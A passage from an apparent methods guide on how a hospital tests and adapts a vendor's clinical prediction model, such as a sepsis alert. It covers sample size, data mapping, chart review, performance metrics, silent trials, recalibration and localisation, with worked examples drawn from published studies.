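The figure for the calibration slope assumes that predicted risks follow the two bell curves described earlier. Riley and colleagues regard that assumption as a last resort for when nobody knows how the scores are distributed. A short pilot run can supply the real distribution, and the hospital can include the pilot patients in the final test. The free program pmvalsampsize, available for R, Stata and Python, does all these calculations.

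Whittle and colleagues expect that the calibration slope will usually require the largest sample, as it did in their two examples. In this hospital, estimating sensitivity requires three times as many patients as estimating the slope, because the outcome is rare and sensitivity is near 50%, where a proportion is harder to measure precisely than near 0% or 100%.

The precision of these measures depends more on the number of cases than on the number of patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, calculates that measuring O/E with a confidence interval 0.2 wide requires 385 patients at an outcome rate of 50%, 1,538 at 20% and 18,839 at 2%. From the highest rate to the lowest, the number of patients required rises 49-fold, while the number of cases roughly doubles, from about 193 to 377.

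This is why a rule of thumb based on the number of cases has some merit. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. For the hospital in the table, 100 cases are enough to meet the O/E and AUROC targets. But a sensitivity of 60% would still be uncertain by almost 10 percentage points either way with 100 cases, and by almost 7 with 200.

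Riley and colleagues object that such rules ignore the model and the setting. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with Covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Testing it requires 949 patients and 408 cases of deterioration, mainly to measure the calibration slope. They also simulated 100 tests of a model whose predictions were correct, each with 100 patients and about 43 cases. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated actual risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests, purely by chance.

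A recent study with 34 cases shows the problem in real data. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting chest drainage*) built a model that predicts which patients will need a chest drain after a lung biopsy and tested it on 400 patients at a second hospital.

| | Result at the second hospital | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
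| O/E | 1.44 | 1.00 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.52 to 1.85 |

Internal validation had given an AUROC of 0.77. The second hospital's interval includes that figure, so the model would pass the shortcut test, but the interval also extends almost to chance. On average, the predicted risks may have been correct, or they may have been little more than half the actual risk. Liang and colleagues call their validation preliminary, and calculated that they would have needed 17,397 patients and about 1,479 cases to meet their strict precision targets. The target for the calibration slope required that many patients, while the target for the AUROC alone would have required 1,106.

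A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3% collects 75 cases in three months and 369 in about 15 months. It can therefore measure O/E during a short silent run, but will probably need past records to measure sensitivity precisely. A small hospital with 30 cases a year would need 12 years to collect 369. It can pool its records with those of similar hospitals that use the same record system, or calculate in advance how wide its confidence interval will be and set its acceptance limits accordingly. For example, with 60 cases from two years, it could estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 12 percentage points.

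### Selecting patients and checking their data

The test should include every eligible patient admitted between two dates. A full year covers both winter infections and summer staffing. The analyst should follow each patient to discharge, because excluding patients discharged after a cut-off date would remove some of the longest stays.

Exclusions are sometimes reasonable, but the hospital should report how many encounters it excluded. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues excluded 8,995 of 207,489 encounters (4.3%) because they lasted less than an hour. They also excluded patients admitted directly to psychiatric care. If a hospital has localised the model, its test must not include patients whose records it used for training. Mass General Brigham trained its version on patients from January to May 2023 and began the test in March 2024.

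For every input, the analyst and the domain expert record the local field, its unit, its codes, the time stamp to use and the meaning of a blank. At Mass General Brigham, the team replaced a blank for oxygen delivery with "room air", meaning breathing without extra oxygen, and left all other gaps for the model to handle. In another hospital's intensive care unit, the same blank might mean that a separate system stores the ventilator data, which a clinician would know but an analyst might not.

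Two checks can catch most mapping errors. The first compares each input's median, range and share of missing values with the vendor's development data. If the vendor reports a median creatinine of 0.9 and the hospital's is 80, the units differ. The second compares what the model received at a given minute with what the chart displayed then, for perhaps 30 patients. The domain expert should choose awkward cases, such as a patient on dialysis, one who arrived from another hospital with outside test results, and one whose blood was tested on the bedside analyser.

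The analyst then needs to confirm that the hospital's installation produces the right scores. Liang and colleagues did this for their online calculator with five test patients. The largest difference between the calculator's probabilities and the original model's was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is a rounding error. Five patients may be enough for a formula with nine inputs, but a model with 66 features needs many more. The vendor can supply fictitious patients with the scores its own software calculates for them, and the hospital can enter these patients in a test copy of its record system. The set should include missing values, extreme values and every category an input can take.

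### Testing a model with a hidden formula

Many vendors keep the model's formula secret, so the hospital sees only the scores. Whittle and colleagues note that an analyst can still test a machine learning model that has no published equation if it gives a probability for each patient. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* explains that a validation study takes the predicted risks as given, so the complexity of the model is irrelevant.

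The hospital needs a complete log of each patient's scores, the time of each score and the model version. It can use this log and the patients' outcomes to calculate the AUROC, sensitivity, PPV, number of alerts and warning time.

Checking calibration takes an extra step if the score is not a probability. The hospital can group its patients by score and count how many in each group had the outcome. The table gives invented results for one year.

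| Highest score before sepsis or discharge | Patients | With sepsis | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 7,000 | 42 | 0.6% |
| 10–24 | 1,800 | 78 | 4.3% |
| 25–49 | 900 | 99 | 11% |
| 50–100 | 300 | 81 | 27% |

A clinician can now read a score of 60 as a risk of about 27%. The hospital derived these risks from the first year's outcomes, so they are bound to match that year. It should therefore check them on the following year's patients.

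Treating the score as a percentage can mislead. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores of Epic's second sepsis model to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the expected calibration error. This calculation groups patients by predicted risk, takes the gap between predicted and actual risk in each group, ignoring its direction, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The error was 0.05 under the Sepsis-3 definition, lower than under the other two definitions, which they take as a sign of better agreement. But an average gap of 5 percentage points is large when only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, since assigning everyone a risk of 2.9% would give an error of zero.

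Without the formula, the hospital cannot see which input produced a strange score, and it can score past patients only if the vendor's software can run on old records. It can learn a little by changing one input at a time for a fictitious patient, for instance by adding a lactate order, and seeing how the score changes. The result may not apply to other patients, because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

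The hospital can also rerun the same fictitious patients through the software every month after the initial check. If a score changes, either the model or the mapping has changed, even if the vendor hasn't announced it.

### Checking the outcomes against patients' charts

The outcome definition is a computer query, which may contain errors. Even a correct query may select patients who did not have the condition or miss some who did, so clinicians need to read a sample of charts.

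Dutta and colleagues checked their queries and outcome definitions against 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if all 35 agreed, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. If the sample came from all encounters, only about one of the 35 patients would have had sepsis. A review of this size can expose a badly written query, but it provides little evidence of how well the definition identifies sepsis.

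Sampling cases and non-cases separately is more informative. Suppose the query finds 300 sepsis cases among 10,000 admissions. Reviewers read 100 of the 300 charts and confirm sepsis in 90, which suggests that about 270 of the 300 are real. They also read 200 charts from the other 9,700 admissions and find one missed case. Even that low rate implies about 49 missed cases across the 9,700 admissions. The query would then have found 270 of 319 real cases, or 85%.

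That estimate is very uncertain, because one case in 200 is compatible with anything from 1 to about 270 missed cases in total. Reading more charts at random would be slow, so the domain expert can suggest where missed cases are likely to be, such as among patients who went to intensive care or received antibiotics for several days. Reviewers can then read more charts from that group and fewer from the rest, and the analyst can weight the results to match the hospital's actual numbers.

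Reviewers may also disagree with one another. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven expert radiologists judged whether 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. All seven agreed on only 52. A statistic called kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For pairs of radiologists looking for pneumonia, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. Liang and colleagues had two observers at each hospital look for emphysema, a form of lung damage, on a total of 200 scans. The observers agreed on 96.5%, and chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, so kappa was (0.965 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.90. Agreement on sepsis is probably closer to that for pneumonia than to that for emphysema, so at least two clinicians should read each chart independently,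 and a third can settle disagreements.

The reviewers must not see the model's scores, which could sway their judgement. PROBAST+AI also includes a question on whether the outcome was assessed independently of the model's inputs. For sepsis, the answer is often no. Epic's model uses blood culture orders as an input, and Sepsis-3 uses them to identify cases. Moons and colleagues do not automatically infer a high risk of bias from a single "no", but the hospital should report the overlap.

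### What to measure

Van Calster and colleagues list four essentials for any test: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit (which weighs true alerts against false ones), and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They publish R and Python code and the data for a worked example, so an analyst can adapt the code to local records. For an alert, the hospital also needs to measure how much work it creates and how much warning it gives.

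| Measure | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Predicted risks that are all too high or too low, and the number of false alerts |
| Calibration plot and slope | Poor ranking: a program that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated |
| Sensitivity | False alerts: a program that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100% |
| PPV | Missed cases: a program that raises one correct alert a year has a PPV of 100% |
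| Alerts per day | Whether the alerts are correct |
| Lead time | The cases that the model never flagged |
| Results by subgroup | Differences too small to detect in groups with few cases |

The worked example tests the ovarian tumour model on 894 women. The AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted (an O/E of 1.23).

O/E can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 2% for 500 patients and 10% for another 500, or 60 cases in all. If the actual risks are 4% and 8%, there are also 60 cases and O/E is exactly 1. The predictions are still wrong in both groups because they are too far apart. The calibration slope, b, detects this kind of error:

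log-odds of the actual risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

In this example, b is about 0.4. The ovarian model had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right, and they were mainly too low. A plot is still necessary, because a model can overestimate moderate risks and underestimate high ones in ways that can't be seen from either number.

Overall accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is best left out. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 97% accurate.

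Lead time is measured only for the cases the model caught, so a median warning of three hours at a sensitivity of 60% means that only 30% of all cases had at least three hours' warning. The 30% figure is more useful to a ward than the median.

Every figure needs a confidence interval. Analysts often calculate one by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the test data, with replacement, and recording how much the result varies. Each sample should consist of whole patients or encounters rather than single predictions. Nearly 400 scores from one four-day stay contain far less information than 400 scores from different people, and treating them as independent makes the interval much too narrow. Dutta and colleagues resampled whole encounters and also allowed for repeat visits by the same patient.

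Estimates for subgroups have wider intervals because subgroups contain fewer cases. At Mass General Brigham, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 among white patients, who had 4,520 cases of sepsis, and 0.85 to 0.94 among patients recorded as multiracial or other, who had 36. A hospital with 369 cases may have only 37 in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, which leaves a sensitivity of 60% uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. The plan should therefore name a few subgroups and give a clinical or ethical reason for each. A difference that appears in one of 20 unplanned comparisons may well be due to chance.

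### Silent mode

A good result on past records does not guarantee that the live software works. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear failure at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will require surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, its AUROC was 0.90. When the team ran it in silent mode from August to December 2020, its AUROC on 523 kidneys was 0.50. At the chosen threshold, it classified every kidney as obstructed.

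The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right obstructed kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC for the same patients rose to about 0.85.

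Specificity did not recover to the same extent. It was about 30%, compared with 69% in the original test, so the model still gave a false alarm for most healthy kidneys. The team retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, in which the AUROC was about 0.91 and specificity was about 53%.

Kwong and colleagues also checked subgroups in the second trial and reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. Only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls. Bootstrapping can produce such an interval because resampling six successes yields only successes. An exact calculation gives an interval of 54% to 100%, so the data are compatible with a model that misses nearly half the obstructions in girls.

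*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists other things to check in silent mode, including delays, missing data and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for. The hospital should also record how many alerts would have fired on each ward and shift. An average of three alerts a day may be manageable, but not if they all come during the night shift, when one nurse covers two wards.

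Someone has to judge whether the alerts would have been useful, but doing so during a patient's stay raises an ethical difficulty. A clinician who reads the hidden scores may see a warning that the ward has missed and would feel obliged to act on it, and the run would then no longer be silent. Reviewing alerts after discharge avoids this. If the reviews suggest that patients are being harmed for lack of an alert, the hospital can end the silent run early under a rule it wrote into the plan.

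The length of the run depends on how many cases the hospital needs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run of 1,052 admissions over six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The team tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay, and examined the results month by month. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for every week of their silent run and detected no decline. Such checks can reveal a sudden fault in the data feed, but six months is too short to reveal slow drift.

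The hospital may also need permission. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, a silent evaluation in the United States usually qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the review board must also determine whether the software is a medical device.

Hospitals have little formal guidance on silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a university-led review that found wide differences in how teams run such trials. Some teams reported measures with no clinical use, and others gave no details of the model's performance in the clinic. A second review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found that methods vary and that no standard exists. An international group, CANAIRI, is drafting guidance. Its paper, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues,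 2025), describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge.

### Reporting the test

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in studies that develop or test a prediction model. It replaces the 2015 version. The checklist marks each item D for development, E for evaluation, or both, so a hospital that only tests a vendor's model can skip the items marked D alone. The evaluation items include every measure and plot used, any differences in performance between sites, and any changes made to the model after the test.

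TRIPOD+AI helps readers see what the hospital did, and PROBAST+AI helps them judge whether the result is trustworthy. For a test of an existing model, PROBAST+AI has 18 questions about the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. The questions include whether every input was available when the model was meant to run, whether the sample was large enough, and how the analyst handled missing data. The assessor then rates the risk of bias in each of the four areas as low, high or unclear. Someone who did not carry out the test should make this assessment, ideally before the hospital decides on the model.

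Moons and colleagues distinguish imprecision, which decreases as patients are added, from bias, a systematic error that more patients cannot remove. If a hospital tests a model with laboratory results dated from when the nurse drew the blood, the measured warning times will be too long whether the test covers 1,000 patients or 100,000. The larger test will make the wrong answer look more certain because its confidence interval will be narrower.

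## Explaining a shortfall and deciding what to do

A local test often produces a lower figure than the vendor's. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the vendor and the hospital measured performance, and some from chance. The rest is a real shortfall, and the right response depends on its cause.

### Recomputing the figure on the vendor's terms

The analyst changes one element of the local test at a time until the test matches the vendor's. The table gives invented results for a hospital comparing its own AUROC with the 0.83 on the fictitious vendor's sheet.

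| Local test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First version: every prediction, admitted patients only, local outcome definition | 0.72 |
| With one score per visit | 0.77 |
| With emergency patients who went home included as well | 0.81 |
| With the vendor's outcome definition as well | 0.79 |

The gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04. The last change widens it, so matching the vendor's method does not always favour the vendor. The effect of each change depends on the order in which the analyst makes the changes, so only the first and last rows are safe to quote.

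If the vendor does not disclose its outcome definition, the hospital can only compare the vendor's figure with a range of results calculated under different definitions. At Mass General Brigham, three definitions of sepsis gave AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94 for the same scores.

The analyst then has to allow for chance in both figures. Suppose the vendor's 95% confidence interval is 0.81 to 0.85 and the hospital's is 0.76 to 0.82. The intervals overlap, and many readers would conclude that there is no real difference. The proper test uses the standard error (SE) of the difference, and each SE is the width of the interval divided by 3.92:

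SE of the difference = √(0.0102² + 0.0153²) = 0.018

The difference is 0.04 ± 0.036, or about 0.00 to 0.08. It is probably not due to chance alone, but it could be very small. In a real example, the declared interval for Epic's readmission model (0.73 to 0.74) touches the interval Patel and colleagues calculated from other hospitals (0.68 to 0.73), yet the same formula gives a difference of just above zero to nearly 0.06.

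A difference too large to be due to chance may still be normal, because the vendor's confidence interval does not account for variation between hospitals. The difference is a reason to investigate, but not evidence that the vendor misled anyone.

### When the AUROC matches

A model can match its declared AUROC at a new hospital and still work less well there than it did for the vendor. In *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a program that flags emergency nurses' triage notes describing self-harm. They built it at the Royal Melbourne Hospital and then ran it on 316,877 notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital.

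| | Melbourne | Latrobe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 73% |
| PPV | 79% | 71% |

Self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe, at 1.7% of visits compared with 1.4%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, this would have raised the PPV to about 82%. Instead the PPV fell, because the program wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the notes that were not about self-harm, up from about 0.3%. This increase barely changes the AUROC, because more than 98% of the notes are not about self-harm and most of those are easy to rank below the ones that are.

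Differences in the wording of the notes explain much of the decline. Patients at Latrobe had more often overdosed on medication, so words such as "taken", "mg" and "panadol" appeared with different frequencies. The ten-year average also does not show a fall in PPV from early 2017 to early 2019.

A model can have a higher AUROC at the new hospital and still give badly wrong risks. In *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) studied PERISCOPE, a commercial model that predicts infections after surgery. Its AUROC for infection within 30 days was 0.82 at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, where they developed it, and 0.85 at a hospital in Genk, Belgium.

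At Genk, 4% of operations led to an infection, compared with 14% at Leiden. The calibration slope at Genk was 1.90, so the predicted risks were much too close together. The calibration intercept, which measures the average error in log-odds, was −1.08. If the researchers calculated it in the usual way, with the slope held at 1, the model overstated the odds of infection almost threefold.

### Comparing the two patient populations

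Once the analyst has ruled out a mapping error, the next possibility is that the hospital's patients differ from the vendor's. A membership model can measure how much they differ. The analyst pools the two sets of records, labels each patient "vendor" or "local", and trains a simple model to predict the label from the inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model cannot distinguish the two populations, while one near 1 means it can separate them almost completely.

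The prediction model may still perform well when the membership AUROC is high, because the populations may differ mainly in an input that hardly affects the predictions. An error in one input's units could also let the membership model separate the two groups perfectly, so the inputs it relies on most are worth rechecking.

The analyst can also reweight the local patients so that they resemble the vendor's:

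weight = share of such patients in the vendor's data ÷ share of such patients in the local data

In the earlier example, half the patients at the first hospital were under 65, compared with four in five at the second. At both hospitals, younger patients had a 2% risk of sepsis and older ones 12%, so the overall rate was 7% at the first and 4% at the second. To make the second hospital's age mix match the first's, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each older one 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate is 7%, so age explains the whole difference. If the second hospital's older patients had a risk of only 8%, the weighted rate would be 5%, and the remaining gap of 2 percentage points between the hospitals would need another explanation.

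When there are dozens of inputs, the analyst can get the weights from the membership model. If it gives a patient a probability m of belonging to the vendor's data, that patient's weight is proportional to m ÷ (1 − m). The analyst can then use these weights to recalculate the AUROC or any other measure.

Weighting makes the results less precise because a few patients get large weights. The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the age weights above, 1,000 patients provide only as much information as 640 unweighted ones. Weighting also cannot make up for types of patient that the hospital never sees.

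### Grading each patient's similarity

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, object that the usual membership model is linear and is fitted to distinguish two datasets rather than to measure how similar they are. In their simulation with two variables, it rated some points far from the development data as more similar to it than closer points.

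They propose an autoencoder instead, which is a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. If the vendor trains it only on development patients, it rebuilds the records of similar patients accurately and those of unfamiliar patients badly, so the size of the error measures how unusual a patient is. The vendor should train the autoencoder on development patients it did not use to train the prediction model.

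Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried the method on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They used four hospitals' data to build a model that predicts death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. Their main measure was the Brier score.

Four of the five hospitals showed a gap between internal and external results. Weighting the patients to match the development data reduced or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, but not at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died (2.8% after weighting), compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded characteristics had a different risk of death at Hospital 5. Weighting cannot correct for this because it uses only those characteristics, not the outcomes.

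Chance could also explain the difference. A rate of 2.7% among 1,672 patients is about 45 deaths, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9% to 3.5%, which includes the other hospitals' rate. A cardiologist might ask why doctors at Hospital 5 inserted the valve through the groin artery in only 56% of patients, when the other hospitals did so in 80% to 95%.

The similarity scores can also show which patients the model suits. Azizmalayeri and colleagues called a patient dissimilar if the score was beyond the 90th percentile of the development patients' scores. The predictions were markedly worse for dissimilar patients at every hospital. Hospitals 2 and 3 had few such patients, so they could use the model and withhold its predictions for them. Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 had many and would do better to adapt the model. Dissimilar patients may have worse Brier scores partly because they are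 sicker, since the Brier score tends to rise with the death rate even if the predicted risks are correct.

### Splitting the loss into patients and outcomes

Other methods divide a loss of performance between a change in the patients, P(X), and a change in the relation between their records and the outcome, P(Y|X). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard two-way formula. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones in the vendor's data, where the two groups are equal in size. Its average error is 15%. At the new hospital, 70% of patients are older, and the model misclassifies 10% of the younger patients and 26% of the older ones, or 21.2% overall. The calculation first changes the mix of patients and then the error rates:

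loss due to patients = (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%) − 15% = 2.0 percentage points

loss due to outcomes = 21.2% − 17% = 4.2 percentage points

About two thirds of the loss therefore comes from the higher error rate among older patients, when that increase is weighted by the new hospital's mix of ages. Weighted by the vendor's mix, the same increase would add only 3.0 points, about half of the loss, so the split depends on which change the analyst makes first. An average can also hide a large loss in one group, so the same paper proposes searching for subgroups in which performance has fallen sharply.

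The two-way formula doesn't work for kinds of patients that appear in only one dataset, because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been for them in the other. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) solves this by comparing outcomes only among the kinds of patients that both datasets contain. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of one dataset and q of the other, its weight is proportional to pq ÷ (p + q). A kind that makes up 10% of both datasets gets about fifty times the weight of a kind that makes up 10% of one dataset and 0.1% of the other.

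This divides the loss into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- **More of the difficult patients the vendor already had.** The vendor can retrain the model on its own data and give those patients more weight.
- **A different outcome for the same kind of patient.** The model needs local outcomes to learn from, or a new input that accounts for the difference.
- **Patients the vendor rarely or never saw.** Someone has to collect records of such patients and retrain the model on them.

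*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) applies a related method to a model that predicts readmission. The model's accuracy fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among patients with heart failure, mainly because of the change in patients. The two inputs that contributed most were diagnoses of a drug-induced or toxic condition and of a mental or substance use disorder in remission. A clinician could check whether the two groups differ in these diagnoses or whether staff just record them differently.

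All these methods split a metric that is averaged over patients, such as accuracy or the Brier score. They don't apply directly to the AUROC, which compares pairs of patients.

The methods also need different things from the vendor:

| Method | What the vendor has to supply |
|---|---|
| Comparing averages | A table of each input's average, spread and share of missing values |
| Membership model and the weights based on it | Each development patient's inputs, for every new comparison |
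| Autoencoder | The trained network and the exact format of its inputs, but no patient records |
| Splitting the loss | Each development patient's inputs, prediction and outcome |

Few vendors are likely to share patients' records, so the autoencoder is the most practical of the detailed methods if the vendor has trained one. To use it for weighting, the hospital also needs a measure of how similar each patient is to its own population, such as a second autoencoder trained on local records. If the vendor supplies only averages, the hospital can see that its patients are older, for example, but it cannot calculate how much of the loss in performance their age explains.

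### Matching the remedy to the cause

The remedies differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest one that could work.

| What the hospital found | What to try first |
|---|---|
| An input with the wrong unit, code or time | Correct the mapping and repeat the test |
| Good ranking, but too many alerts or too few cases caught | Change the threshold |
| Good ranking, but predicted risks too high or too low | Recalibrate |
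| Poor ranking because local patients resemble one another | Look for new inputs, or judge whether the model is useful as it is |
| Poor ranking because the same record means a different risk | Localise the model |
| Poor results in one group of patients | Exclude that group from the alert, or localise |

### Changing the threshold

Changing the threshold takes almost no effort, and the value a vendor suggests may suit few hospitals. The table shows Wong and colleagues' results for Epic's second sepsis model at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. The last row is calculated from their figures.

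| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |

At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three hospitals. Michigan would have to check almost four times as many patients as MetroHealth to reach the same sensitivity, so a threshold that suits one hospital's staffing could give another's staff more patients than they can check.

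To choose a threshold, the analyst lists the sensitivity, PPV and number of alerts per day at each possible score, and the domain expert looks for a score that meets all the acceptance limits. The hospital should then confirm the choice on later patients, because the score that works best in one sample does so partly by luck. In the statement quoted by Jercich, Epic says each health system needs to set thresholds "for each type of user". A pharmacist who reviews a list once a shift can tolerate more false alerts than a doctor whose work the alert interrupts.

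Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed cases and false alerts. At Latrobe, sensitivity and PPV were both lower than in Melbourne. A higher threshold would probably have restored the PPV, but the model would then have missed more cases of self-harm.

### Recalibrating the predicted risks

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. In its simplest form, it adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds. If the outcome rate falls from the vendor's 7% to a local 2%, the amount is:

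ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) − ln(0.07 ÷ 0.93) = −3.892 + 2.587 = −1.305, or about −1.31

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.386. The corrected log-odds are −2.691, which is a risk of 6.3%.

This calculation is right only if patients with the same record have the outcome less often at the new hospital. If the rate is lower because the patients are healthier, the predictions may already reflect that. In the example of the two age groups, the second hospital's rate was 4% instead of 7%, but a prediction of 12% for an older patient was correct at both. Correcting for the change in rate would wrongly reduce that prediction to 7%. A safer method is to compare the number of cases predicted locally with the number that occurred, and choose the correction that makes the two agree.

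If the predictions are also too far apart or too close together, the hospital needs a slope as well:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The previous section described a model that predicted risks of 2% and 10% for two groups whose actual risks were 4% and 8%. With a = −1.49 and b = 0.43, the formula corrects both. Recalibration needs far fewer patients than retraining because only a and b have to be estimated from local data. The analyst should still test the recalibrated model on patients whose records were not used to estimate them.

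As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC. It may not change which patients set off an alert either. If the hospital lowers the threshold from 20% to 6.3% to match the recalibrated predictions, the software flags the same patients as before. Recalibration matters when clinicians read the predicted risk itself, or when the threshold is the risk at which they want to act.

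### Localising the model

If the model ranks patients poorly because their records mean something different at the new hospital, it has to be retrained on outcomes from that hospital. Van der Meijden and colleagues retrained PERISCOPE on 58,575 operations at Radboud University Medical Centre in Nijmegen and 69,410 at Genk, then tested the original and retrained versions on operations from 2022 and 2023 at the same hospitals. The table shows the results for infections within 30 days.

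| | Nijmegen, before | Nijmegen, after | Genk, before | Genk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Calibration slope | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.41 | −0.06 | −1.08 | −0.02 |

Recalibration alone could have corrected much of the error in the slopes and intercepts, but it could not have raised the AUROCs. Retraining produced similar gains when Nijmegen or Genk was the development site, so the Leiden model was not unusually poor.

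Each hospital in effect got a new model, built from local data with the same inputs and method. Of the most influential inputs, only one, whether the operation was high-risk, mattered consistently at all three hospitals. The definition of infection relied partly on how long patients received antibiotics, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning local prescribing habits. Two of the study's authors, including the first, work for the company that sells PERISCOPE, and a third is the company's chief executive and a major shareholder.

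Localisation does not always produce a good model. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* describes models developed in the UK and adapted to two hospitals in Vietnam. With extra training on data from the first hospital, the AUROC there rose from 0.577 to 0.707, and at the second it rose from 0.515 to 0.653. Adaptation therefore turned nearly useless models into mediocre ones. At the first hospital, specificity did not improve, and the adapted models still wrongly flagged about six in ten patients without the condition.

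The size of the gain from localising Epic's second sepsis model is unknown, because Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues tested only localised versions, and Tuttle and colleagues tested only the original. A hospital that pays for localisation should therefore run both versions on the same patients.

Localisation takes a lot of data. Retraining used operations from eight years at Nijmegen and four at Genk. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would need three and a half years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends. At a sepsis rate of 3%, those encounters would include about 1,050 sepsis cases.

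Retraining takes even more work if people have to label the outcomes by hand. Rozova and colleagues retrained their program on Latrobe's notes alone, adding a year at a time, and needed all six years from 2012 to 2017 to match its original AUPRC. They estimated that labelling would take 6,320 person-hours. At their rate of up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, that would cover all ten years of notes, so labelling six years would probably take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

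Retraining on too few cases can overfit the model. Its AUROC on the records used for retraining will rise even if it ranks next year's patients less accurately. The hospital should keep the most recent year out of the training data and test on it, as van der Meijden and colleagues did with their last two years. If the localised version does not clearly beat the original, the original is the safer choice. The vendor's declared figure does not apply to a localised model, so the hospital has to repeat the whole local check.

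### Weighing true alerts against false ones

After these adjustments, the hospital still has to decide whether the alert does more good than harm. Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients. The remaining term, p, is the lowest risk at which clinicians would want to act. At that risk, the expected benefit of acting on a patient with the condition just balances the expected harm of acting on one without it:

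p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm

If p is the lowest risk at which clinicians would act, the harm of a false alert is p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit of a true one. The harm is 1/19 of the benefit when p is 5%, and 1/9 when p is 10%.

At an outcome rate of 2%, the invented sheet gives 16 true alerts and 147 false ones per 1,000 patients:

at p = 5%: 0.016 − 0.147 × 1/19 = 0.0083

at p = 10%: 0.016 − 0.147 × 1/9 = −0.0003

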